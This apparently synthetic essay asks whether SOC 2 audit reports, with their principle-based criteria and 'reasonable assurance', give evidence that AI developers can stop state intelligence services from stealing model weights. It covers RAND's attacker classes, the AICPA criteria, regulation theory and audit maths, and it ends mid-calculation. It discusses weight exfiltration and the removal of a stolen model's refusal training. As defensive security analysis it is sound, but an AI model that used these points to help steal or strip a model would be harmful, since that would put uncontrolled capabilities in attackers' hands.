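# SOC 2 reports and the theft of AI model weights by states: what principle-based criteria and reasonable assurance can show

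## What is a SOC 2 report, and who would steal a model's weights?

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on the controls a company uses to protect a system that it runs for its customers. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the standards for the examination. Cloud hosts, payroll processors and software firms use these reports to answer customers who ask whether their data will be safe. AI developers now use them too, but a leading developer also holds the weights of its most capable models, and a foreign intelligence service may want those weights badly enough to spend years trying to copy them. A customer or regulator might ask whether a clean SOC 2 report is any reason to think the weights are safe from such a service.

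### The accountant's report

A control is a measure that management has put in place against some risk, such as a rule that a second engineer must approve every change to production software. In a SOC 2 examination the company itself (the AICPA's term is "service organization") chooses and runs the controls, hires the accounting firm that will examine them, and writes a share of the report. A table that sets three of the AICPA's examinations side by side, *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, lists the parts of a full report:

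- the system description, in which management sets out the system and its controls;
- management's assertion, a written statement that the description meets the AICPA's criteria for descriptions, that the design of the controls was suitable, and that the controls worked;
- the auditor's opinion on those same points;
- the auditor's tests of the controls, with the results.

An opinion without qualification is called a clean opinion. It means the auditor concluded that the controls gave reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, that the company met its service commitments and system requirements. It does not mean that the company is secure in general. Service commitments are what management says it has promised customers, and system requirements are what the system must do to keep those promises. The auditor judges the controls against the trust services criteria, a set of outcome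 statements under five headings (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy). The criteria leave management considerable freedom in how to meet them.

SOC 2 reports come in two types. For a Type I report, the auditor looks at design on a single date, such as whether the company had the rule about the second engineer on 30 June and whether the rule was a sensible answer to the risk. A Type II report covers a period, often six or twelve months, and the auditor has to test whether engineers followed the rule during that time. Type II is the stronger evidence, and developers prefer to advertise it.

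Two details of scope matter more for an AI developer than for most companies. First, the examination normally covers a system that provides a service, not the whole organisation, so a developer could obtain a report that covers the product it sells to businesses but not the cluster on which it trains its next model. Second, if the system depends on another firm's services, such as a rented data centre, management may choose what the AICPA calls the carve-out method, which excludes that firm's controls from the examination. A reader has to check the system description to see whether either exclusion applies.

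Many people with an interest in a SOC 2 report cannot read it, because the AICPA restricts it to the company and to customers, business partners, prospective customers and some regulators who know enough about the system and its risks to understand it. Someone who sees "SOC 2 Type II" on a developer's website has usually not seen the boundary of the system or the list of tests. The AICPA has a separate examination, SOC for Cybersecurity, which normally covers an entire organisation's security programme and results in a report for general readers.

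### The weights

A trained AI model consists of a structure, called its architecture, and its weights, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, singles out the weights for protection because they are the product of all the expensive inputs: computing power, training data and improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The figures are old, but the large difference between training and running costs makes theft attractive.

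A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, and RAND notes that the thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves. After that, in RAND's words, "abusing the model without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible". Filters on requests and answers, usage logs and the power to close an account are all part of the developer's own service, so a copy on somebody else's computers runs without them. Training can also make a model refuse certain requests. A stolen copy keeps these refusals, but whoever holds the weights can remove them by training the model further. The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. Citing press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

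The size of a frontier model (one at or beyond the best of its time) helps the defender. Its weights take up terabytes, so moving them out of a building or across a network takes time and leaves traces. Unlike the model's architecture, the weights are too large for an engineer to memorise.

Theft of weights is different from distillation, in which a company asks a rival's model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The company can do this as a paying customer, without access to the weights, so a developer could protect its weights perfectly and still lose much of their value. RAND lists distillation among its 38 ways of attacking a model, but the defences against it are mostly limits on customers and have little to do with who can access the weights.

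### Five classes of attacker

Whether a model's weights are secure depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND defined five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which describe a single operation by the people, time and money behind it. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop operations in the class of the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scheme from weights to the know-how behind them and kept the same definitions of attackers.

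| Class | People | Time | Budget | What the attacker starts with | Matching security level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1, amateurs | One, with some professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1: likely stops amateurs |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
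| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, access | SL3: likely stops syndicates and insiders |
| OC4, standard operations of leading cyber powers | 100, including spies and specialists in physical entry | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
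| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access that took decades to build | SL5: may plausibly stop most such operations |

RAND treats the classes as thresholds along a continuum, and the figures are rough equivalents. An OC4 operation, for example, is about as capable as 100 such people with a year and $10 million. The insider is an odd fit for OC3, with far fewer resources than a syndicate but with authorised access. RAND grouped the two because a robust defence against either costs about the same.

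The state attackers that matter for weight theft are in OC4 and OC5. OC4 operations are routine, and the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 of them a year, so a developer can be a target without being a top national priority. OC5 covers the few operations that a major state cares about most, with budgets a hundred times larger. RAND is also less confident about stopping OC5 operations. It says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, but only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations.

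The budgets probably also understate the threat. RAND points out that a state has often already paid for much of what it needs to break into a system. Its services build tools and footholds once and use them many times, so attacking one more target costs much less than the total. As for scale, RAND cites press reports of 231 cyber operations by American spy agencies in 2011, and estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations.

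### Are states after AI developers?

Much of the public evidence from 2026 is about capability and interest. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which told investors before its stock market listing in November that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anthropic also warned in the filing that state-backed actors could put pressure on staff after they join. A false identity does not prove a government sponsor, but the companies are spending as if some of the sponsors were governments. Constantin, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services to watch its own employees.

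Other reporting bears on whether states are able to steal weights. *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters story of 5 December in The Jerusalem Post, describes a *New York Times* report that suspected Chinese hackers used an AI-driven tool to help them get into sensitive CIA and FBI networks. Reuters could not confirm the report, and China has historically denied such allegations. If the report is right, the hackers got past two agencies that have dealt with foreign spies for much longer than any AI company has. The story also says that the security firm CrowdStrike judged in June that hackers with ties to China had been the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the past year.

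*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in a Chinese government journal as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen was writing about a danger to China, and the article is not evidence of an attack on either developer. But it does show that the head of a major intelligence service knows these models by name and thinks they matter, which hints at a motive for stealing them.

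The best-documented form of copying is distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is good evidence of demand for the models' capabilities, but weak evidence that weights are being stolen. It could even be evidence against theft, since a company that already had a stolen copy would have less need to send millions of queries.

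None of these cases involves a state taking a frontier model's weights. That is limited reassurance, because RAND gives reasons to doubt that the public would hear of such a theft. Most intruders of this calibre go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI are at or just below SL3, the level meant to protect against criminals and insiders. Anthropic disputed this, objecting that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). That is a fair point about method, though an outside assessor can miss weaknesses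 as easily as strengths.

### Vague, or aimed at nobody?

Two complaints about SOC 2 are easy to confuse. The first is that its criteria are vague, because they state outcomes and let management choose the controls. This makes SOC 2 a principle-based standard, whereas a prescriptive standard lists the controls itself. The second complaint is that the criteria don't specify which attackers the controls must stop. A standard is threat-calibrated if it names a class of attacker that the defence must withstand.

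A standard can take either side of one question with either side of the other. The trust services criteria are principle-based and name no attacker. The payment card industry's security standard is prescriptive and names none either. It sets a minimum length for passwords, for example, and that length is the same whether the person guessing is a bored teenager or a signals intelligence agency. RAND's definition of SL4 names its attacker exactly and is silent on how to stop it, so it is threat-calibrated and principle-based. RAND's benchmarks, the lists of measures that go with each level, are threat-calibrated and prescriptive: at SL2, weights may sit only on servers and never on a laptop. (The benchmarks are less binding than they look. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow that an organisation may reach the same goals in a somewhat different way, and they do not regard the lists as a complete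 standard.)

A longer and stricter list of controls would not be enough to fix SOC 2, because vagueness is not its only problem. A developer could comply with a very long list that nobody had written with OC4 in mind. A standard could also leave every control to management and still be extremely demanding, provided that it named an attacker and somebody competent could tell whether the chosen controls would hold against that attacker.

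Suppose a developer has a clean Type II opinion and the system boundary includes the weights. The opinion should raise our estimate of the developer's chances of stopping an OC4 or OC5 operation only to the extent that developers who can stop such an operation are more likely to get a clean opinion than those who can't.

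## Who decides how strong the controls must be?

The AICPA wrote the SOC 2 criteria for companies of every kind, and about half of the criteria come from a framework that accountants use mainly to check financial reporting. The criteria don't require more of companies that face stronger attackers, so a clean SOC 2 opinion does little to separate developers who can stop a state from stealing model weights from those who can't.

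### How the AICPA built the criteria

The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) contains 33 "common criteria" in nine groups. An examination of security alone needs only these criteria.

| Group | Subject | Number of criteria | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC1 | Control environment: integrity, board oversight, competent staff | 5 | COSO |
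| CC2 | Communication and information | 3 | COSO |
| CC3 | Risk assessment | 4 | COSO |
| CC4 | Monitoring of the controls themselves | 2 | COSO |
| CC5 | Control activities: choosing controls and turning them into policy | 3 | COSO |
| CC6 | Logical and physical access | 8 | AICPA |
| CC7 | System operations: detecting attacks and failures, responding to them | 5 | AICPA |
| CC8 | Change management | 1 | AICPA |
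| CC9 | Risk mitigation: business disruption and vendors | 2 | AICPA |

The *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* of the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) sets out 17 principles of good internal control, and the AICPA adopted all of them as criteria. According to IAS Plus' *AICPA Proposed Revision of Trust Services Criteria* (2017), the AICPA proposed this in 2016 so that accountants could use the criteria for whole organisations as well as single systems. The other 16 criteria cover most of what a security engineer would recognise as security. The AICPA added them as supplements to COSO's twelfth principle, that a company puts its controls into effect through policies and procedures.

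The AICPA lists points of focus under each criterion. Those under CC6.1 include encrypting data and dividing a network into segments. Management may adapt the points of focus or substitute others, and use of the criteria "does not require an assessment of whether each point of focus is addressed". In *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, Colby (2023) counts 61 criteria and almost 300 points of focus across all five categories.

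In 2022 the AICPA revised the points of focus but left the criteria unchanged. The most relevant revision, described in EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), divides risk assessment into smaller parts. Management identifies threats and vulnerabilities, then estimates how likely a threat is to exploit a vulnerability and how much damage would follow. It should also consider the risk that remains after its controls, and whether to accept, reduce or share it. This is a better way to assess attackers, but management still decides which ones to consider.

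The 2022 edition of the trust services criteria seems to be the latest. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, which matches the criteria to a catalogue of security controls, uses that edition, downloaded from the AICPA on 1 November 2026. Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing Standards Board proposes changes to attestation standards* reports a proposal to change the general rules for this kind of examination. Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards* gives 15 June 2029 as the earliest effective date. The proposal concerns how accountants carry out and report on examinations, and would not change the trust services criteria.

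### Risk, access and detection

The four criteria on risk assessment all come from COSO. Under CC3.1, management sets objectives "with sufficient clarity" for people to identify the risks to them. Under CC3.2 it identifies "risks to the achievement of its objectives", under CC3.3 it considers "the potential for fraud", and under CC3.4 it identifies changes that could disrupt its controls. The points of focus for CC3.2 mention malicious acts, and they list accepting a risk as one of the ways management can respond to it. Those for CC3.3 include "unauthorized acquisition, use, or disposal of assets", which could cover theft, but they are mostly about managers and staff who face temptation or pressure and don't fit a foreign intelligence service well.

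CC6 is more directly relevant to weight theft. CC6.1 calls for access controls over "protected information assets" "to protect them from security events to meet the entity's objectives". CC6.2 and CC6.3 cover accounts and permissions, including "least privilege", the rule that people get only the access their jobs need. CC6.4 restricts entry to buildings "to authorized personnel", and CC6.5 covers the disposal of equipment. CC6.7 restricts the "transmission, movement, and removal of information", which stealing weights requires, and CC6.8 covers malicious software.

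All of these are relevant to model weights, but none specifies how strong the measures must be. For instance, the point of focus on encrypting stored data applies "when such protections are deemed appropriate based on assessed risk", and management itself assesses that risk.

CC6.6 is a possible exception. It calls for measures "to protect against threats from sources outside its system boundaries" and, unlike CC6.1, does not refer to the company's objectives. Taken literally, it would cover every outside threat, including those from the most capable states. No auditor could sensibly apply it that way, because no company would pass. In practice the auditor has to decide which outside threats count, and the obvious basis is again the company's commitments and its own risk assessment.

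CC7 covers detecting and responding to attacks. Under CC7.1, the company looks for changes that create new weaknesses and for "susceptibilities to newly discovered vulnerabilities". This helps against attackers who use published flaws, but much less against an OC5 operation, which can use flaws that no defender has discovered.

Under CC7.2 the company monitors its systems for "anomalies that are indicative of malicious acts", among other things. The points of focus list six kinds of event that could cause an anomaly:

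- a breach of physical barriers;
- misuse of access by authorised staff;
- use of stolen credentials;
- a break-in from outside;
- the compromise of an outside party that has authorised access;
- the connection of unauthorised hardware or software.

The list is a good one because a state might try all six routes, but it only names them. A company could monitor every route well enough to catch a criminal and still miss a patient professional working for a state. The last three criteria in the group (CC7.3 to CC7.5) cover how the company evaluates, contains and recovers from incidents. Recovery can restore a service that has gone down, but it does little about stolen weights because the developer cannot recall the copy.

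### Where an attacker's strength could enter

The common criteria name no attacker, but many of them contain the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives", which could still introduce one indirectly. The AICPA explains that in a SOC 2 examination these objectives are the service commitments and system requirements. Everything else follows from them in four steps.

**Management states its commitments.** The AICPA notes that these usually appear in contracts, service level agreements or public statements such as privacy notices. *SOC2 Section III Decoded*, a guide from the accounting firm Boulay, adds that the commitments apply to most of a product's users. A developer could promise its customers that it will withstand a foreign intelligence service, but the AICPA does not require such a promise, and the developer's lawyers would probably advise against it.

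There are other ways to bring a specific attacker into the examination at this step. System requirements can come from laws and industry guidelines, so they would include protection against an attacker named in law. EY suggests that a company should also consider whether adopting a security framework amounts to a commitment. A developer that publicly adopted RAND's SL4 might therefore bring OC4 attackers into its examination. It could also ask for a "SOC 2+" report, in which the auditor also covers a framework from outside the AICPA. Some developers, including Anthropic, have said publicly which attackers they plan for, though a safety policy is not clearly a commitment to customers. Unless a law requires it, management decides whether to do any of this.

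**Management assesses the risks to those commitments.** A threat matters in this assessment to the extent that it endangers a commitment. Suppose a company has committed to keeping customers' data confidential and the service running. If a spy copies the weights but leaves the customers' data alone and doesn't disrupt the service, the company has still kept both commitments. Management could therefore correctly conclude that weight theft is a minor risk to its service commitments.

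Management chooses the controls, which under CC5.1 should reduce risks "to acceptable levels". The AICPA does not set those levels. COSO's points of focus on objectives refer to management's choices and its tolerance for risk, so a company that tolerates little risk and one that tolerates more can both satisfy CC5.1 with very different controls.

**The auditor judges the controls against the company's commitments.** The auditor's procedures in Cybele Software's public report (2026) follow the usual order, beginning with "obtaining an understanding" of the system and of the commitments and requirements that management has already set.

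Management can therefore choose to consider a state attacker at any of the first three steps, and the auditor will then take that attacker into account. But no step requires management to plan for an attacker of any particular strength.

The developer also makes its service commitments to customers, who may lose nothing if a state steals a model's weights, because the service continues and their data may be untouched. The harm falls on whoever the thief uses the model against, on the developer's country if the model has military value, and on the developer's shareholders. The developer has made no service commitments to these people, except the few who are also customers.

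The AICPA's confidentiality category narrows this gap a little. It can cover "trade secrets and intellectual property", so management may designate the weights as confidential information and have the auditor examine how the company protects them. The audit can then reflect the developer's own interest in its weights. Controls that keep intruders away from customers' requests may also protect the weights, because the servers that process those requests have to hold the weights too. Whether the controls reflect anyone else's interests depends on the law or on management's sense of responsibility.

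### Developers A and B

Two hypothetical developers sell access to similar models. Each developer's system under examination includes the servers that hold its weights, and both promise customers, in the same words, to take appropriate measures against unauthorised access.

Developer A plans against criminals who would sell or ransom what they steal. In its risk assessment, it rates an attack by a state as unlikely and accepts the risk. Developer B assumes that an intelligence service will spend a year on the operation and try to recruit its staff. Both then work through the points of focus under CC6.1.

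| Point of focus | Developer A (criminals) | Developer B (a state's intelligence service) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory of assets | A list of all storage that holds weights, with a review every quarter | The same list, plus automatic deletion of any copy outside two approved clusters |
| Authentication | A password and a code from a phone | A hardware key that works only on company terminals in a guarded room |
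| Restricted access | Forty engineers can read the weight files | No engineer can read the files; staff use the model through a narrow interface, and two people must approve any exception |
| Network segmentation | A firewall between the office network and the cluster | A separate network, with a cap on outgoing data just above what customers' answers need |
| Encryption | Encryption on disk, but not in memory while the model runs | Encryption on disk and in memory, with decryption only inside chips that first check the software |
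| Protection of keys | The cloud provider's standard key service | Keys split among several devices, so that no single administrator can release them |

Each developer addresses every point. An auditor can test A's controls, find that they worked as A described, and conclude that A meets CC6.1. Another auditor can do the same for B. If the rest of both examinations goes well, both companies receive clean opinions with the same standard wording.

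B may even have the harder examination, because the auditor tests the controls that a company includes in its description, and there are more chances for a recorded lapse with B's two-person rule than with A's firewall.

A customer with both full reports could see many of these differences in the system descriptions and the lists of tests. But neither opinion would establish whether B's controls would stop an intelligence service, because neither auditor tried to answer that question.

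The opinion helps to rule out a third developer, one that never closes the accounts of people who leave and that an amateur could steal from. But if A and B are equally likely to pass, passing gives no reason to think that a developer is B rather than A.

### The case for leaving it to management

Writing the criteria this way makes sense because the same 33 have to fit a payroll processor, a cloud host and an AI developer. A single list of controls would be excessive for some companies and too weak for others. A mandatory list would also become outdated. One written in 2017 would probably not have covered terabytes of model weights in the memory of AI chips.

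*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) offers a general theory of when management-based rules work. It divides regulation into three types by what the government prescribes. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or methods, and performance-based rules prescribe results. Management-based rules require a company to study its own risks and make a plan, and usually to follow it.

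Their main example is HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points), a system of food safety rules. It requires a meat or fish processor to find the points in production where it can control contamination, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and correct any failure. The processor chooses the limits and the methods. A SOC 2 examination is legally voluntary and a private body writes its criteria, but it follows much the same sequence of objectives, risk assessment, controls and checks.

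Coglianese and Lazer see several advantages in this approach. Managers know more than regulators about their own operations, so their solutions may be cheaper and more effective. Staff may also be more willing to follow rules that their own company wrote, and companies are free to experiment. The case for the approach is strongest when the government cannot easily measure the result it cares about and companies differ so much, from one another or over time, that no single technology suits them all.

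Weight theft meets the first condition. The result that matters is whether anyone has copied the weights, and a skilled thief can copy them without the developer noticing, so a year without a known theft is weak evidence of security.

The second condition holds only in part. SOC 2's clients vary widely, but frontier AI developers are few, hold the same kind of asset and run it on similar hardware. Writing common rules should be easier for them than for fruit juice makers, no two of which use the same ingredients, techniques and facilities, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But AI developers' technology changes quickly, and Coglianese and Lazer also count change over time as a reason for flexibility. On balance, their two conditions favour letting developers choose their own controls.

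Incentives are the bigger problem. Coglianese and Lazer model a company's decision in two stages. The company first decides whether to plan, which costs *C*. Carrying out the plan brings a net payoff *M*, but until the company has planned, it knows only the expected value, E(*M*). Without enforcement, the company plans only when E(*M*) is greater than *C*, and carries out the plan only when *M* is greater than zero. A regulator can change this with two expected penalties, *P*₁ for failing to plan and *P*₂ for planning and then failing to act. The company will then carry out a plan that loses money if the loss is smaller than *P*₂.

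*M* includes only the company's own gains and costs. It is probably positive for defences against criminals, because the controls are fairly cheap and a theft would be expensive. Defences against an OC5 operation cost far more and may slow research, while much of the harm they prevent would fall on outsiders. *M* could easily be negative for these defences even where the public would gain a great deal from them.

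Private and public interests partly overlap, because a developer has its own reasons to keep a foreign competitor from getting an expensive model for free. But Coglianese and Lazer think that companies most often lack sufficient reason both to plan and to act. They note that food processors underinvest in safety partly because contaminated food is hard to trace to a particular plant, and a theft that nobody has noticed can't be traced at all.

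SOC 2 has versions of both penalties. A company that makes no risk assessment fails CC3, and one that ignores its own controls risks a qualified opinion and the loss of customers. But there is no penalty for a plan that sets its goal too low. In food regulation, the government sets the goal of safe food and can act against a processor that ships contaminated products, whatever its plan looked like. In a SOC 2 examination, management sets the goal through its commitments. Coglianese and Lazer expect that where a regulator cannot evaluate companies' planning, companies will tend to carry out the plans that cost them least.

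The record of management-based rules is mixed. A Massachusetts law requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but does not require them to follow the plans. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging, but the figure is self-reported, and the facilities may have carried out only the projects that saved money. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that such strategies can yield positive results but are unlikely to be reliable enough to become the mainstay of environmental protection.

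Regulators can also combine the types. The US Department of Agriculture lets meat processors write their own food safety (HACCP) plans, but sets its own standards for levels of *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. The equivalent for AI developers would be for somebody other than management to specify the attacker, and for the developer to choose the defences. Most of the case for flexibility applies to the choice of defences, because managers know most about that. They have no similar advantage in judging what a foreign intelligence service can do, or how much protection the public needs from it.

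### Would a competent auditor object?

A defender of SOC 2 might say that the auditor makes up for what the criteria leave open. States' interest in AI models is well known, so a competent auditor would reject a frontier developer's risk assessment that ignored it.

The standards give this reply some support. The AICPA's guide for auditors, *SOC 2 Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), includes updated guidance on risk assessment. According to a contents list reproduced by the bookseller World of Books, the matters an auditor should consider before accepting the work include the competence of the audit team, whether management is likely to have a reasonable basis for its assertion, and whether the main service commitments and system requirements are appropriate. The auditor must then collect enough suitable evidence to support an opinion. If a frontier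 developer had never considered theft by states, an auditor would have good grounds under CC3.2 to ask why.

The developer could answer the objection by adding a line to its risk assessment. Developer A has such a line. It considered theft by states, rated the risk as low and accepted it. To reject A's assessment, the auditor would have to show that accepting the risk conflicts with what A promised its customers. If A promised "appropriate measures" to protect their data, this would be hard to show. An auditor might argue that the promise itself is inappropriate for a company with such valuable weights, but the natural test of a promise to customers is whether it suits them, and A's may well do so.

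The AICPA defines criteria as complete if they omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect "decisions of the intended users". For a SOC 2 report, those users are mainly customers and business partners. The AICPA has concluded that the trust services criteria are suitable, so an auditor who applies them has little reason to add a test on the public's behalf. The auditor has to judge the controls against the company's commitments and consider whether those commitments are appropriate. The criteria don't require the auditor to specify an attacker or estimate its strength.

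Some auditors would do more than they must, but the experience of food inspectors suggests that judging a plan is much harder than checking whether a company follows it. Coglianese and Lazer report that the USDA had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant under its authority, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its HACCP plan, not whether the plan was well designed. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought it could take up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. The FDA visited fish processors once a year and looked at one product line, which was not running in about half the cases. These findings are from the early years of HACCP, and inspection may have improved since. An accounting firm could also hire security specialists, whereas the meat inspectorate lacked comparable experts.

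The firm's incentives are worse, however. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, and Coglianese and Lazer expect private certifiers to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors, to satisfy their clients. They also warn that companies gain little from listing hazards that an inspector is unlikely to notice, especially if the remedy is expensive. An attack by an intelligence service is such a hazard. Readers also cannot assume that an auditor is competent. The AICPA says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a vendor of SOC services, and that it will act against any members who did not follow professional standards. The allegations are unproven and may involve only a few firms.

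An unusually determined auditor might press developer A to plan for attacks by a state. If A declined but kept its modest promises to customers, the auditor would struggle to find a criterion that justified withholding a clean opinion.

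## What does reasonable assurance mean against an attacker who chooses where to strike?

A SOC 2 report uses "reasonable assurance" in two ways. The auditor has reasonable assurance that the opinion is right. The opinion is that the company's controls give reasonable assurance that the company will keep its service commitments and meet its system requirements. Neither use gives a probability that the controls would survive an attack. The methods behind both also work best on failures that occur at random, whereas a thief looks for failures to exploit.

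### Two claims in one sentence

Both uses occur in one sentence of METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and the accounting firm Insight Assurance examined the platform METR uses to run the tests. The firm writes that it had to "obtain reasonable assurance about whether" the controls were suitably designed "to provide reasonable assurance that" METR would meet its commitments and requirements.

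The auditor's own assurance is about evidence. The Center for Audit Quality (2022), which represents the auditors of US public companies, says this "high but not absolute" level is the same as in an audit of financial statements. Accountants give only limited assurance in a review, and none in an agreed-upon procedures engagement, where they just report what they found. So "high" ranks the auditor's assurance above that of a review, and has nothing to do with an attacker's skill.

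The standards don't put a number on "high" either. IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200* requires the auditor to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to "an acceptably low level". The American wording in PCAOB's *AT Section 101* is "appropriately low", in the auditor's professional judgment. (The AICPA wrote that standard, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US audit regulator, still keeps it in its rulebook. SOC 2 auditors now follow newer AICPA standards built on the same idea.)

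The controls provide assurance about the company, and this assurance isn't quantified either. The reports of Mango (2026), which sells practice management software to accountants, and QuesTek (2026), which runs a digital platform called ICMD, use the same formula as METR's. Its meaning depends on what each company has promised. METR's security commitments are sensible and include restricting access by role, detecting intrusions, scanning for vulnerabilities, running penetration tests and encrypting customer data, but they don't mention any class of attacker.

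Suppose a developer went further than the standards ask and estimated a 99% chance of keeping its commitments next year. That would still not be the number a customer needs if the worry is a state. Leaving aside every other way to fail,

P(commitments kept) = P(no attack) + P(attack) × P(controls hold, given an attack).

If the chance of a state attack is 1% and the controls would certainly fail against one, the sum is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, so the developer's 99% figure is correct. But the customer needs to know how likely the controls are to hold if a state attacks, and the total is very weak evidence of that when attacks are rare.

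The same problem can arise in a company's risk assessment. METR scores each risk by likelihood and impact, and management creates tasks for the risks that score highly on both. This is a reasonable way for an organisation of about 30 people to set priorities. But a frontier developer using the same rule could set aside theft by a state if management thought it unlikely, even though it would be disastrous.

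### The risk that the auditor is wrong

Auditors have a simple model of how they might come to give a wrong opinion. *AT Section 101* defines attestation risk as the risk that the auditor unknowingly fails to modify a report on something that is materially misstated, where "materially" means badly enough to influence a reasonable person. In financial audits the term is audit risk. CPAI's *The risk suite*, a guide for accountants who want to avoid liability claims, sets out the usual formula:

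audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

In a SOC 2 examination the possible misstatement is management's claim that its controls were suitable and, for a Type II report, that they worked. The three terms then have roughly these meanings:

- Inherent risk is the chance that the claim would be materially wrong if the company did nothing to check it.
- Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch the error.
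- Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too.

To use invented numbers, if inherent risk is 0.5, control risk is 0.4 and detection risk is 0.25, audit risk is their product, 0.05. The auditor can assess the first two but change only the third. If the company's own checks are twice as unreliable, so that control risk is 0.8, the auditor has to halve detection risk to 0.125 to bring audit risk back to 0.05, by testing more items or using better tests. *AT Section 101* treats what auditors learn directly, by inspecting something, observing it or testing how it operates, as more persuasive than what they learn second-hand.

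Control risk is the chance that the company fails to notice that its own claim is wrong, not the chance that an intruder gets past a control, as the name might suggest. None of the three terms measures the chance that an attacker succeeds. An auditor could in principle reduce audit risk to zero and be certain that a developer's controls met its commitments. A state could still steal the weights if the developer had planned only for criminals, as the hypothetical developer A did.

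The AICPA's proposed changes to its examination standards would require auditors to do more to assess the risk of misstatement, including from fraud, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*. When examining whether internal controls work, auditors would assess that risk in light of the controls' underlying objective. This could make opinions more reliable, but in a SOC 2 examination the objective would still come from the company's commitments.

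### What the standard disclaimer leaves out

Insight Assurance's report on METR has a short paragraph headed "Inherent Limitations", which uses standard SOC 2 wording. It says that every system of internal control has limits, "including the possibility of human error and the circumvention of controls". It adds that conclusions about the controls may not hold in the future, because conditions may change or staff may stop following the procedures.

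Accountants have good reasons for these exceptions. The AICPA's auditing standard *An Audit of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) lists lapses in judgment, human failures, collusion and improper override by management. If two employees must approve each payment, for example, they would have to collude to steal. In an ordinary company it is fairly rare for both to be dishonest and to trust each other enough to try, so it makes sense to accept that risk and disclose it.

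These things are less rare when the attacker is an intelligence service, which can recruit one employee, blackmail another, and design its whole operation to circumvent controls. The disclaimer therefore sets aside as unavoidable much of what a state would do.

The AICPA is more explicit about limitations in SOC for Cybersecurity, its separate examination of whole security programmes. Venuto (2025) reports in *Cybersecurity Assurance* that the limitations section also covers flaws in components from outside manufacturers, failures by vendors, and attackers with evolving, sophisticated techniques. This is a fair list of the ways a capable state gets in, though the AICPA's exact wording may differ from this blogger's summary.

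METR's report is a Type I report, so the opinion holds only "if its controls operated effectively", which the auditor did not test. The opinion also assumes that Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, protects its data centres and destroys old equipment properly. A customer worried about a break-in at the data centre would therefore have to rely on Amazon's own SOC 2 report, which METR reviews every year and which gives another auditor's opinion about Amazon's commitments.

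### Twenty-five approvals and no exceptions

In a Type II examination, the auditor usually can't check every instance of a control, so they check a sample. Suppose a company requires a second engineer to approve every change to production software. Engineers made 2,000 changes during the year, and the auditor picks 25 at random and finds an approval for each.

If the true share of unapproved changes is *p*, the chance of a sample with no exceptions is about (1 − *p*)²⁵. To find the highest *p* that the sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

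*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113.

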